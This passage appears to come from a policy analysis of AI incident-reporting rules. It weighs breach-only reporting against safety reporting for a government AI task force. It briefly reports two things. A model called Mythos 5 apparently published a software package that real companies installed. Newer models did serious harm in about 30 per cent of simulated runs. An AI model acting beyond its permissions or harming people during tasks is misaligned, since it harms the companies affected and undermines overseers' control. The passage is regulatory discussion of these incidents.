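The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, including on how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The choice between "safety" and "security" could directly affect what companies must report. Under a rule that covered only breaches, Anthropic would have to report the package that Mythos 5 published, because real companies installed it. It would not have to report that newer models still did serious harm in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, although a regulator trying to prevent the next breach would also want to know that.
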